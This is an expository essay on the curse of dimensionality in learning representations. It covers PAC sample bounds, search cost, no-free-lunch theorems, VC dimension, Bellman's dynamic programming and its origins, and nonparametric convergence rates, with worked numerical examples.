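# The Curse of Dimensionality in the Search for Representations

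## How candidate representations are counted and what choosing among them costs

The curse of dimensionality is a family of problems in which the work, data or memory a task needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase in the 1950s. In machine learning it usually refers to inputs with many coordinates. Ten values along each of ten axes make a grid of ten billion points, and few data sets come close to filling it.

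The number of possible settings for a learner's adjustable parameters grows in the same way. Many learning systems adjust both how they describe their inputs and the rule they apply to that description, and each additional parameter multiplies the number of possible descriptions. Ten parameters with 256 possible values each allow about 10^24 combinations. About a thousand examples are enough to choose safely among that many candidates, but trying them one at a time, at a billion a second, would take tens of millions of years.

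### Inputs, feature maps and predictors

Suppose a plant's seeds germinate only when the soil temperature is between 10 and 30 degrees. A learner gets a list of past sowings and must predict the outcome of new ones. The temperature is the input, the outcome is the label, and a sowing with both recorded is an example.

A linear predictor multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant and predicts yes if the total is positive. It can't predict germination from the raw temperature, because it can divide the scale at only one point, and germination starts at one temperature and stops at another. A feature map, or representation, is a function that turns the raw input into a list of numbers, called features, which the linear predictor uses instead. If the features are the temperature x and its square x², the predictor can use the rule 40x − x² − 300 > 0, which is linear in the features though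 not in the temperature. The left side equals (x − 10)(30 − x), so the rule holds exactly when the temperature is between 10 and 30 degrees.

Here x and x² are fixed features, meaning somebody chose them before seeing any data, and the examples determine only the weights and the constant. Some methods with fixed features never write the features out and instead use a kernel, a similarity function between two inputs that equals the inner product of their features (the sum of the products of matching entries). For the features x and x², the kernel of two temperatures s and t is st + s²t². A kernel can have a short formula even when the list of features is infinitely long.

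Learned features come from a feature map with its own parameters, which the learner fits to the data. Suppose there are three features of the form max(0, ax + b), each with its own a and b. Each feature is zero on one side of some temperature and rises in a straight line on the other. The feature map then has six parameters, and the linear predictor on top has four more (three weights and a constant). Two features are enough to give the right answers for the seeds, so the third can have weight zero. For example, max(0, x − 10) − 2·max(0, x − 20) rises from zero at 10 degrees to a peak at 20, returns to zero at 30 and is negative above that.

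The hypothesis class H is the set of all predictors a learner could output, and |H| is its size. A candidate's training error is the share of the given examples it gets wrong. Its test error is the probability that it is wrong on a new example from the same source. A learner can measure only the training error, but the purpose of learning is a low test error. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some predictors to others that fit the same data. The decision to use squares and the limit of three features are both inductive biases.

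Three quantities matter in learning any representation: the number of candidates, the sample complexity and the search time. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to reach a stated error with a stated probability. Search time is the computing time needed to find a good candidate once there are enough examples to recognise it. Both tend to grow with the number of candidates, which makes them easy to confuse, but they grow at very different rates.

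### The data needed to choose from a finite class

If each of the germination rule's ten parameters is stored in 8 bits, it can take 256 values, so the rule has 2^80 possible settings, or about 1.2 × 10^24. Some settings give the same predictor because they differ only in the order of the three features, so 2^80 is an upper bound on the number of distinct candidates.

We assume for now that at least one candidate fits perfectly, and that the learner returns some candidate with no mistakes on the training examples. That candidate may still be bad, meaning that its test error exceeds ε, and have labeled the training examples correctly by luck. A bad candidate labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and n independent examples all correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). For ε = 0.05, a given bad candidate has less than a 5% chance of labeling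 60 examples all correctly.

The learner chooses after seeing the data, however, and with so many candidates a lucky one may well exist. The union bound covers this case: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad candidates, so the probability that any of them passes is at most |H|·e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no larger than a chosen failure probability δ, and solving for n, gives

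n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every candidate that fits the training data has a test error of at most ε. This guarantee is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. The guarantee holds for any source of examples, as long as the draws are independent and the test examples come from the same source.

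When ε and δ are both 0.05, about 1,170 examples are enough. This is the sum of ln(2^80), about 55.5, and ln(20), about 3.0, divided by 0.05. With that many examples, a given bad candidate passes with a probability of at most about 4 × 10^−26, so the probability that any of 1.2 × 10^24 such candidates passes is at most about 5%, the permitted limit.

Now suppose that germination also depends on soil moisture. The learner adds a second ten-parameter rule for moisture and predicts germination only when both rules are satisfied. The twenty parameters have 2^160 possible settings, the square of the earlier number. The logarithm only doubles, so the number of examples needed rises to about 2,280.

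| Class | Candidates | Examples needed (ε = δ = 0.05) | Blind search at a billion candidates a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed features, 4 parameters to fit | 2^32 | about 500 | 4 seconds |
| Three learned features, 10 parameters | 2^80 | about 1,170 | 38 million years |
| Two such rules together, 20 parameters | 2^160 | about 2,280 | about 5 × 10^31 years |

Comparing the top two rows shows how much more data is needed to learn the representation. The six parameters inside the feature map add 48 bits. At ε = 0.05, each bit requires ln 2 / 0.05, or about 14, more examples, regardless of the size of the class, so fitting the features as well as the weights needs about 665 extra examples. Each bit also doubles the number of candidates, and with it the length of a blind search that tries them one by one. As bits are added, the amount of data needed therefore grows only linearly, while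 the length of the search grows exponentially.

The base-2 logarithm of a class's size is also the number of bits needed to specify one of its members. Any predictor in a class of 2^80 can be described in 80 bits by its position in a list, so a class is small exactly when its members can all be given short descriptions. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) uses this to give a partial mathematical justification of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable. The justification is that a short rule that agrees with many examples is unlikely to do so by accident.

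Perfect fit is a strong assumption. Thermometers err and some seeds are dead. When no candidate is perfect, a single mistake no longer rules a candidate out, and the learner has to compare error rates. For one fixed candidate, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value) puts the probability that training and test error differ by ε or more at 2e^(−2nε²) at most. The union bound then gives

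n ≥ (ln(2|H|) + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²),

and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves both versions in a few lines each. For the ten-parameter rule the requirement is now about 11,800 examples, ten times as many as before. It guarantees that the training error of every candidate is within 0.05 of its test error, so the candidate with the lowest training error is at most 0.10 worse than the best in the class. Halving ε now quadruples the data instead of doubling it, because telling a 20% error rate from a 25% one is harder than telling zero from five. The dependence on the number of candidates is still logarithmic.

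### The cost of finding the right candidate

The derivation does not show how to find a candidate that fits. The theory omits this by design. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) points out that the definition of PAC learning leaves out computational efficiency, and that theorists who care about running time add it as a separate requirement.

The search takes thirty-eight million years only if it ignores the structure of the problem, and for the seeds it doesn't have to. Sorting the 1,170 sowings by temperature and noting where the outcomes change gives the two boundaries in a fraction of a second. There is a general shortcut when the features are fixed. Each example places a linear constraint on the weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the constraints in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This doesn't work when the features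 are learned, because the weights on top multiply the parameters inside the feature map, so the constraints are no longer linear. The search time therefore depends on both the class and the available methods, whereas the bound on the number of examples depends on the class alone.

Some problems have no known shortcut even though the data are sufficient to solve them. A survey, *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), calls this a statistical-computational gap and illustrates it with the planted clique. In a population of a million, each pair of people is acquainted with probability one half, except that k chosen people all know one another. The task is to find the chosen group from the list of acquaintances. If the group has fewer than about 40 people (2·log₂ of the population), no method can succeed, because mutually acquainted groups of that size also arise by chance. Somewhat above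 that size, exhaustive search works in principle, but there are about 10^192 groups of 40 to try. Known fast methods need a much larger group. The survey is mainly about whether fast algorithms for the sizes in between are impossible or just undiscovered.

Hardness results for learning follow the same pattern. Functions that logical circuits of a limited size can compute have short descriptions, so a modest number of examples is enough to identify a good one. Yet Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, restates a theorem of van Rooij and colleagues that no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing on all the problems such circuits solve, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory (that NP is not contained in BPP) is false. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable. Sutherland objects that the theorem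 shows only that each fast algorithm fails on some of these problems, not that human-like behaviour is among them. The objection seems right, and it applies to worst-case results on search in general. They rule out a fast method that works for a whole class, but a particular problem may still have exploitable structure.

### All functions at once: no free lunch

The logarithm keeps data needs low only while the number of candidates is a single exponential. A predictor whose input is the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible inputs. A Boolean function assigns yes or no to each input, so there are 2^1,048,576 Boolean functions. If the class contains all of them, ln|H| is about 727,000, and the formula for a perfect fit gives 14.5 million examples, nearly fourteen times the number of distinct inputs.

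A direct argument shows that the difficulty is real, not an artefact of a loose bound. For any input absent from the training examples, exactly half of the functions that agree with those examples output yes, so the examples carry no information about the correct answer. If every input is equally likely, the 1,170 examples that sufficed for the seeds cover about 0.1% of the inputs, and any learner that reproduces the labels it has seen has an error of 49.9%, averaged over all functions. To reduce that average to 5%, a learner must have seen 90% of the inputs, which takes about 2.4 million random draws. Adding one more question doubles that number. In this case the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of questions, because the logarithm of the number of candidates does too.

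The no-free-lunch theorem extends this to every learner. In Sutherland's proof, a learner sees m examples drawn from 2m equally likely inputs, which are labelled by coin flips. The examples reveal at most half of the labels, and any prediction about the rest is right half the time, so the test error averages at least one quarter over the labellings. At least one labelling must therefore give the learner an expected error of one quarter or more. Since an error rate cannot exceed one, the error on that labelling is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. For 20 questions, the argument covers any learner with up to 524,288 examples. The bad labelling differs from learner to learner, and a learner whose class contained that labelling and little else would do well on it.

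David Wolpert's earlier no-free-lunch theorem follows from much the same reasoning. It states that all learners perform equally well on inputs outside the training data, averaged over all possible labellings. Taken literally, this would make machine learning pointless. Sutherland recounts a story about a well-known theorist who declined to help some scientists because he knew nothing about their field and so, by the theorem, had nothing to offer.

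The theorem's weak point is its uniform average. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues that treating all labellings as equally probable already assumes that training data are no evidence about anything else. It is also an odd assumption about the world. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and there are too few short programs for most objects to have one. Fewer than one in 2^1000 of the Boolean functions on 20 inputs has a program more than 1,000 bits shorter than its full table of answers. A uniform draw therefore almost always produces patternless noise, whereas *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) argues that real problems disproportionately produce data of low complexity. It remains true that a learner without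 any inductive bias learns nothing about unseen inputs, and that a learner with one does well to the extent that the bias matches the problem.

### How an inductive bias enters the formula

Leaving functions out of the class is the crudest form of bias. A small change to the derivation admits a gentler one. Before seeing the data, give each candidate h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most one. Such a weighting is a prior. In the union bound, instead of dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally among the candidates, allot to each the share δ·P(h). The shares still sum to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, any candidate h that fits the examples perfectly then has a test error of at most ε once

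n ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The term ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is the weight assigned to candidate h in advance, replaces ln|H|. The two are equal when all candidates have the same weight. Otherwise, the term depends on the successful candidate's weight and not on the size of the class.

Suppose a code gives 80-bit descriptions to 2^80 of the 2^1,048,576 Boolean functions discussed earlier. Half of the total weight is spread evenly over these functions and the other half over all the rest, so no function is excluded. If the true function is among the favoured ones, its weight is 2^−81 and the learner needs about 1,180 examples, some 14 more than if the class had contained only those functions. If the true function is not among them, the requirement returns to 14.5 million.

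*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) bases its general argument on the version of this bound for imperfect fit. In that version, for errors between zero and one, the test error exceeds the training error by at most the square root of (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n). Wilson distinguishes restriction biases, which remove candidates, from soft inductive biases, which only rank them, and recommends the soft kind. In one demonstration, he fits polynomials to three regression problems of different complexity, with training sets of various sizes. A second-order polynomial is too rigid for some of the problems, and an ordinary fifteenth-order polynomial is too flexible for small training sets. A fifteenth-order polynomial with a penalty that increases with the order of each term does at least as well as both throughout, because it uses the high-order terms only when they are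 needed to fit the data.

The bound holds even if the prior is false or differs from the one the learner uses, though a badly chosen prior makes the guarantee weaker. The most common choice gives a candidate with a description of k bits a weight of about 2^−k, so the number of examples needed is proportional to the length of the description. With such priors, the bound gives meaningful guarantees even for networks with millions of parameters.

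*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) shows on a small scale what happens without a suitable prior. It compares neural networks on Boolean functions of seven inputs, of which there are 2^128, with an "unbiased learner" that treats all functions below a complexity cap as equally likely and returns any of those with the lowest training error. The number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so complex functions dominate the unbiased learner's choices as the cap rises. Networks with the common activation function max(0, z) had a bias towards simple functions strong enough to offset this growth. Networks with large initial weights, which put them in a "chaotic" regime, had too weak a bias, and their errors could be as large as the unbiased learner's.

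However, simplicity depends on the language of description, since a function that is short to state in one language can be long in another. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) notes that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so to some simplicity bias, which leaves open why one such bias should suit the world better than another. The formula quantifies the effect of an inductive bias once someone has chosen it, but evidence that the choice is good has to come from experience with the kind of problem at hand.

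### Classes with infinitely many members

Real-valued parameters make |H| infinite. Rounding them makes it finite, but the count then depends on how many bits each parameter gets. With 64 bits per parameter instead of 8, the ten-parameter germination rule appears to need about 8,930 examples instead of 1,170, although the two versions behave almost identically. Three other measures of the size of a class do not depend on the number format.

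The covering number counts nearly identical functions as one. It is the number of balls of a given radius needed to cover the class, where a ball contains all functions within that distance of its centre. Its logarithm is the metric entropy. For example, covering a d-dimensional cube of side 1 to a precision r takes on the order of (1/r)^d balls, so the metric entropy is about d·ln(1/r), which is linear in the number of parameters, as ln|H| was. For a class of functions, the radius refers to the functions' values, and the number of parameters can be a poor measure of the class's complexity. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, cite a formula with just three parameters, built from two cosines and a rounding step, that comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function on an interval. However, closer approximation can require parameters with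 ever more digits. They argue that one should therefore count parameters multiplied by bits per parameter, and that the metric entropy of the target class is a lower bound on the number of bits any method needs.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of yes-or-no predictors is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The germination rule with real-valued parameters has a VC dimension of five. Its three features put at most three bends in the line, which leaves at most four straight pieces. Each piece crosses zero at most once, so the prediction changes at most four times along the temperature scale. The rule therefore cannot give six temperatures alternating labels, which would require five changes. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, once the number of inputs exceeds the VC dimension, the number of distinct labellings grows only polynomially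 with the number of inputs. On 1,000 temperatures the rule can produce at most 8.3 trillion of the 2^1000 possible labellings, and a union bound over labellings can replace the one over candidates.

With the VC dimension as the measure of a class's size, the upper and lower bounds on the data needed agree up to constants and logarithms. A finite VC dimension is sufficient for learning. It is also necessary, as the coin-flip argument shows when applied to a set of inputs that the class can label in every way. The VC dimension is often close to the number of parameters, but Zhao gives a standard counterexample, the rule that outputs yes when sin(ax) is positive. This rule has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension, because a large enough a makes the wave fit any labels on suitably placed points.

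Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit noise on the training inputs. The calculation assigns each input a random label of +1 or −1, finds the function in the class that correlates best with these labels, and averages that correlation over many random assignments. A class containing a single function scores zero, and a class that can fit any labels scores one. Unlike the VC dimension, Rademacher complexity depends on the data, so flexibility in regions with no inputs does not raise the score.

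The VC dimension and Rademacher complexity measure how much the members of a class differ from one another, not how simple they are. Sutherland observes that adding one fixed function, however intricate, to every member leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged. Both measures also depend on the whole class, including members that the learner would never return, whereas the penalty in the prior-weighted bound depends on the one it does return. Wilson regards this as the reason they fail to explain the success of very flexible models, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, likewise hold that large networks generalise better than classical theory can guarantee.

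### Three sources of error

For a given class and search method, the final error splits into parts with different remedies. One part, approximation error, is the test error of the best candidate in the class. Suppose that soil temperatures x are spread evenly from 0 to 40 degrees and the correct answer is yes between 10 and 30. The best a linear predictor on x can do is answer yes above 10 degrees or yes below 30, and either rule is wrong a quarter of the time. More data cannot reduce this error, but using both x and x² as features reduces it to zero.

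Estimation error is the additional error from ranking candidates on a finite sample. The formulas above bound it, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Optimisation error arises when the search stops before reaching the candidate that fits the sample best. More data will not eliminate this error, but more computing time may, as may choosing a class whose structure a fast algorithm can use.

Enlarging a class by making its features adjustable typically lowers the approximation error. It usually raises the estimation error only modestly, because that error depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates or on a substitute for it. Optimisation error has no comparable general bound. A learner with 2^80 candidates and 1,170 examples has enough information to predict germination. But if it has no better method than blind search and examines a billion candidates a second, it will have covered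 only about one in 38 million of them after a year.

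## Bellman's tables and the origin of the term

In the summer of 1949 Richard Bellman was a consultant at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica that worked for the US Air Force. A colleague, Ed Paxson, suggested that he study decisions made in stages, where each decision changes the situation for the next one. Bellman called his approach dynamic programming. *Some Aspects of the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1955) treats "programming" as another word for planning or scheduling, not in the computing sense. In autobiographical passages reprinted in Dreyfus's *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman says he chose the name partly to hide mathematical work from a Secretary of Defense who hated the word "research".

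### From complete plans to one stage at a time

The obvious way to solve such a problem is to list every possible sequence of decisions, work out what each one yields and pick the best. Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1956), a three-page note written that January, shows how quickly this becomes impractical. With two decisions at each of ten stages, choosing them all at once means finding the best point in a twenty-dimensional space.

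Suppose the manager of a reservoir decides every month for ten months how much water to send to farms and how much to run through the turbines. With ten options for each decision, there are 100 pairs of decisions a month and 100^10 = 10^20 complete plans. At a billion plans a second, checking them all would take about 3,000 years. The simplex method, a standard procedure, can solve problems with hundreds of variables if every relationship is linear, but Bellman wanted to handle nonlinear and random processes too.

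Bellman avoided this problem by looking for a different kind of solution. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) blames the high dimension on "a demand for too much information". In month four, the manager doesn't need to know what to do in month five. The manager only needs a rule, called a policy, that gives the right decision for the current state. The state is the set of quantities that describe the present situation. For the reservoir, the state can be the water level.

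The principle of optimality makes such a rule computable. Whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy must be the best ones for the resulting state. Otherwise the manager could keep the first decision, switch to a better continuation and do better overall. Bellman recalled replying "Of course not. It's not even precise" when a colleague, Oliver Gross, objected that the principle wasn't rigorous.

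For the reservoir it becomes an equation. Let f_k(s) be the highest total return obtainable from water level s with k months left. Then

f_k(s) = max over a and b of [ g(s, a, b) + f_(k−1)(s′) ],

where a and b are this month's two decisions, g is the immediate return and s′ is the water level they leave behind. With no months left the return is zero. The calculation starts with the last month and works backwards, storing the best achievable value for every state in a table.

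A smaller example shows the steps. Three units of water must last three months, with one decision a month and the returns below.

| Units released | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

In month 3 the best choice is to release whatever is left, so 0, 1, 2 and 3 units are worth 0, 4, 6 and 7 respectively. At the start of month 2, three units are worth 11, because releasing two earns 7 and keeps one unit that is worth 4 later. The same comparison gives values of 0, 4 and 7 for zero, one and two units. The manager starts month 1 with three units. Releasing one earns 5 and leaves two units worth 7, for a total of 12, and no other first move does better. The best plan is therefore to release one unit, then two, then none, and the manager has found it without listing the possible plans.

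In the full problem, each month's calculation chooses only two numbers, a and b, for each state. If the water level has 100 possible values, the computer tries 100 pairs of decisions at each level in each of ten months, for a total of 100,000 evaluations, instead of trying all 10^20 complete plans. Twenty months would need 200,000 evaluations, while the number of complete plans would rise to 10^40. The method also works when rainfall is random. The equation then uses the average of f_(k−1) over the possible new levels, and the policy adjusts to the rain that actually falls, unlike a plan fixed in advance.

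### How the table grows

The principle works only if the state includes everything about the past that affects the future. A reviewer in *Economica*, whose review is reproduced in MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books*, complained that Bellman's 1957 book never stated this kind of condition clearly and gave no example of a process that violates it. Adding variables to the state usually satisfies the condition. If next month's inflow depends on the snow in the mountains, the state needs a second variable. A second reservoir adds a third, and an electricity price that drifts from month to month adds a fourth.

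Each new variable with 100 values multiplies the size of the table by 100. With four state variables the table has 10^8 entries, and with six it has 10^12. The number of states now grows exponentially, rather than the number of plans. Bellman (1956), in *Multi-Dimensional Maximization, Dynamic Programming and Economic Lot Size*, makes the same point about dividing resources among activities: the method puts no limit on the number of stages, but computers limit the number of resources.

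In the 1950s, memory was the first limit on dynamic programming. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, call the method extremely efficient for one state variable and feasible for two. A table for three variables with 100 values each needs a million entries, more than the machines of the time could hold. A millionfold increase in memory allows only three more variables at the same resolution.

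Occasionally a formula makes the table unnecessary. In one of Bellman's examples, a machine can work in either of two gold mines, and on each use it either extracts a fixed share of the gold there or breaks for good. The state is the amount of gold left in each mine. The best policy is to choose the mine with the higher ratio of expected immediate yield to probability of breakage. For example, a mine with an expected yield of 45 and a 10% risk of breakage (a ratio of 450) is a better choice than one with an expected yield of 105 and a 30% risk (350). This calculation takes one line of arithmetic, however finely one divides the amounts of gold. But Bellman reports a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro, which shows that the rule fails for more complicated processes.

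### When Bellman coined the phrase

Bellman tried several descriptions of the difficulty. In 1954 he wrote of the "price of excessive dimensionality". In the note of January 1956 he promised a "drastic reduction in dimensionality" and didn't mention a curse. In *Dynamic Programming and Lagrange Multipliers* (Bellman, 1956), dated 21 May, he wrote that the method "founders on the reef of dimensionality".

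Later writers variously trace the phrase "the curse of dimensionality" to a 1956 RAND report, the preface to the book *Dynamic Programming* (1957), and *Adaptive Control Processes* (1961). Ellis (2024), in *The Curse of Dimensionality*, quotes the sentence from page ix of the preface to what Ellis calls a 1956 technical report: "All this may be subsumed under the heading 'the curse of dimensionality'." On the same page, Bellman warns that problems with many variables are "quite definitely not routine" to solve. He was describing the difficulty of having many variables in general, not only the problem with tables.

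*Curse of dimension*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, cites the 1957 book instead. The report and the book are probably the same work, or two versions of it, since Bellman listed the book as "in press" in April 1956 and a review in *Econometrica* describes the published volume as a RAND Corporation Research Study. The term therefore most likely originated in the preface, written in 1956 or early 1957, but the book's publication in 1957 is the safer date to cite. Bellman (1961), the control theory book, is too late to be the origin, because he was using the phrase in technical work by early 1958.

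### Coefficients in place of a table

One of Bellman's remedies was to charge a price for a resource instead of tracking how much of it is left. This removes a state variable, but the computer must then repeat the calculation at different prices until total use matches the amount available. The remedy that matters most for the study of representations, which he published with Stuart Dreyfus in 1959, eliminates the table.

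They approximate the value function f by a weighted sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree (the first three are 1, c and (3c² − 1)/2). For one state variable c, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the computer stores only the weights a_0 to a_R in

f(c) ≈ a_0·P_0(c) + a_1·P_1(c) + … + a_R·P_R(c).

At each stage, the computer calculates the best achievable value at a few carefully chosen states. Whenever it needs the value of a next state, it evaluates the previous stage's polynomial. Each new coefficient is a weighted sum of the new values, which the computer can discard once it has the coefficients.

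With several state variables, the polynomials include products of the variables. The next table compares the storage needed, counting all polynomials up to a total degree of 5 or 10. Bellman and Dreyfus give the figures for up to five variables, but misprint 66 as 55. The last row follows from the same formula.

| State variables | Table entries | Coefficients, degree 5 | Coefficients, degree 10 |
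|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 10^4 | 21 | 66 |
| 3 | 10^6 | 56 | 286 |
| 4 | 10^8 | 126 | 1,001 |
| 5 | 10^10 | 252 | 3,003 |
| 6 | 10^12 | 462 | 8,008 |

For a fixed degree, the number of coefficients grows only polynomially with the number of variables, but computing time grows exponentially. If the method uses eleven points along each axis, five state variables need 11^5 = 161,051 points at every stage, which is still far fewer than 10^10. Bellman and Dreyfus acknowledged that they used extra computing time to save "memory capacity, which does not exist".

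They tested the method on a six-stage problem with one state variable. Its values differed from those of an ordinary table by at most 0.014 at the seven states they list, where the values range from 0 to almost 9. The test was easy because the costs were squares and the state changed by a quadratic rule, which made polynomials a natural choice. It also gives little evidence of how the method would perform with four or five variables, where the saving would matter.

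The Legendre polynomials are a fixed feature map, so they limit which functions the method can represent. If each number takes 8 bits, a table for four state variables can represent up to 2^800,000,000 different functions, while a polynomial of degree ten can represent at most 2^8,008. The method works when the true value function is close to one of these polynomials. If the turbines shut down below a certain water level, the value function may jump there. Polynomials are continuous, so any polynomial approximation must be off by at least half the jump's height somewhere nearby. Raising the degree doesn't remove this error, but adding one feature that switches from zero to one at that water level would.

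Someone who knows where the jump is can easily add that feature. Otherwise the learner has to find it by fitting the features as well as the weights. *Value function approximations (VFAs)* traces approximate dynamic programming back to a 1959 paper by Bellman. It also describes a line of work that uses neural networks to approximate value functions, beginning with Paul Werbos's 1974 dissertation on backpropagation.

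### From computing to data

Bellman's calculations were limited by computing time and storage, not by data, since any entry in the table could be computed from the equation. In numerical analysis the phrase has kept this computational sense. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, a problem suffers from the curse when the computation required by even the best algorithm grows exponentially with the dimension. Whether it does depends on which functions the algorithm must handle and what kind of guarantee is required. For many classes of functions, no fixed set of evaluation points small enough to be practical can guarantee an accurate integral in high dimensions. Yet averaging the function at n random points gives an expected error of at most about 1/√n in any dimension.

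Counting evaluations is close to counting data, since each evaluation gives the function's value at one point. But a numerical analyst can always evaluate the function at another point of their choice, while a statistician often has only the examples that already exist.

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest example, illustrates this problem. It works well when the closest example is similar enough to the input to have the same label. If examples are spread evenly over a cube, halving the typical distance to the nearest one takes twice as many examples in one dimension, about a thousand times as many in ten and about a million times as many in twenty. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional cube is also near its surface. By a formula in Ellis's notes, half of the points spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube lie within a distance of 3.3% of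 the cube's width from its surface.

Venkatesh, Snapp and Psaltis (1992), in *Bellman Strikes Again!*, derived an exact expression for a classifier's error with a finite number of examples. For a family of smooth distributions, they showed that this error approaches its unlimited-data value dramatically more slowly as the dimension rises, and their simulations matched this result. They called it an "analytic validation of Bellman's curse of dimensionality", although the scarce resource was now labelled examples instead of computer memory.

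Bellman's remedy also applies to learning from examples. If a function of four variables is a polynomial of degree ten, 1,001 suitably placed examples without noise determine it, whereas filling in a table with 100 values per variable would take at least 100 million.

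## Fitting a smooth function with features fixed in advance

Assuming that a function is a polynomial of degree ten is a strong assumption. Often nobody knows a suitable formula, and the only safe assumption is that the function is smooth, meaning that similar inputs have similar outputs. A learner can then use one fixed feature for each small region of the input space, and find each feature's weight without a search by averaging the training outputs in its region. However, the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

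Suppose a grower wants to predict the height of seedlings from d soil measurements, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each example pairs measurements x with a height y = f(x) + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The examples cover the cube of possible inputs evenly. The grower doesn't know f, but knows that its values at any two inputs differ by no more than the largest difference in any single measurement.

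### Balancing bias against noise

Cutting the cube into cells of side h gives (1/h)^d cells. The feature map has one feature per cell, equal to 1 if the input lies in that cell and 0 otherwise. The best weight for a feature is the average height of the examples in its cell. The result is a table like Bellman's, except that its entries come from noisy examples rather than from an equation.

Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Since f varies by at most h within a cell, the squared bias is at most h². Noise adds a variance of about 1/(n·h^d), because each cell averages about n·h^d of the n examples. Smaller cells reduce the bias but contain fewer examples, so the variance grows.

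With h = 0.1, the squared bias is at most 0.01, and 100 examples per cell reduce the noise to 0.01. One soil measurement gives ten cells and requires about 1,000 examples. Ten measurements give ten billion cells and require about 10^12 examples for the same accuracy.

Smoother functions allow larger cells. If f has s bounded derivatives, the learner can fit a polynomial of degree s − 1 in each cell instead of a constant. By Taylor's theorem, such a polynomial can come within a distance of order h^s of f, so the squared bias is of order h^(2s). Setting this equal to the noise term 1/(n·h^d) gives the best cell size, h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), and

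mean squared error ≈ n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

For s = 1, the mean squared error falls as n^(−2/3) with one input, n^(−1/6) with ten and n^(−1/51) with a hundred. Reaching a root-mean-square error of ε takes a number of examples proportional to (1/ε)^(2+d/s), so halving ε takes 2^(2+d/s) times as many examples. Noise accounts for a factor of 4 and the extra cells for the remaining 2^(d/s).

| Inputs | One derivative (s = 1) | Two derivatives (s = 2) | As many derivatives as inputs (s = d) |
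|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.7 | 8 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 128 | 8 |
| 100 | 5 × 10^30 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 8 |

Each entry is the factor by which the data must grow to halve the error. In *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) rearrange the formula to find how many inputs a given amount of data can handle. If the function has two derivatives and all constants are set to one, 10,000 examples are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.1 with up to four inputs, but not for an error of 0.01 even with one input.

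The last column of the table describes only how the error shrinks, not how large it is at the start, so the curse can still apply there. When s = d, the polynomial in each cell has degree d − 1 in d variables. It has 92,378 coefficients with ten inputs and about 4.5 × 10^58 with a hundred, so even a single cell requires an impossible number of examples. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics warns that classical results on rates contain unknown constants that depend on d, so they are not always enough to determine whether a problem suffers from the curse.

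### Why no other method has a better rate

Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that even methods more sophisticated than averaging within cells cannot improve on the rate. Under regularity conditions, the best possible root error for a function with s derivatives is of order n^(−s/(2s+d)), the square root of the expression above. This is a worst-case result, meaning that for any method, the class contains functions on which the error falls no faster.

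Stone's theorem also covers estimating derivatives, which is harder. If f has two derivatives, halving the error in the grower's estimate of height takes 5.7 times as much data, while halving the error in the estimate of how quickly height changes with temperature takes 32 times as much. Limiting the largest error anywhere in the region, instead of the average error, worsens the rate by only a logarithmic factor.

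Metric entropy, the logarithm of the covering number, explains where the limit comes from. A flat function can be given a small bump in every cell, each pointing either up or down. The bound on the derivatives restricts the bumps to a height of order h^s. Every pattern of ups and downs gives an allowed function, so there are 2^((1/h)^d) of them. If the bumps have height ε, the number of cells is of order (1/ε)^(d/s). Describing a function in this class to within ε therefore takes about (1/ε)^(d/s) bits. A theorem of Birman and Solomyak, which Mao and Xu use throughout their analysis, confirms this order.

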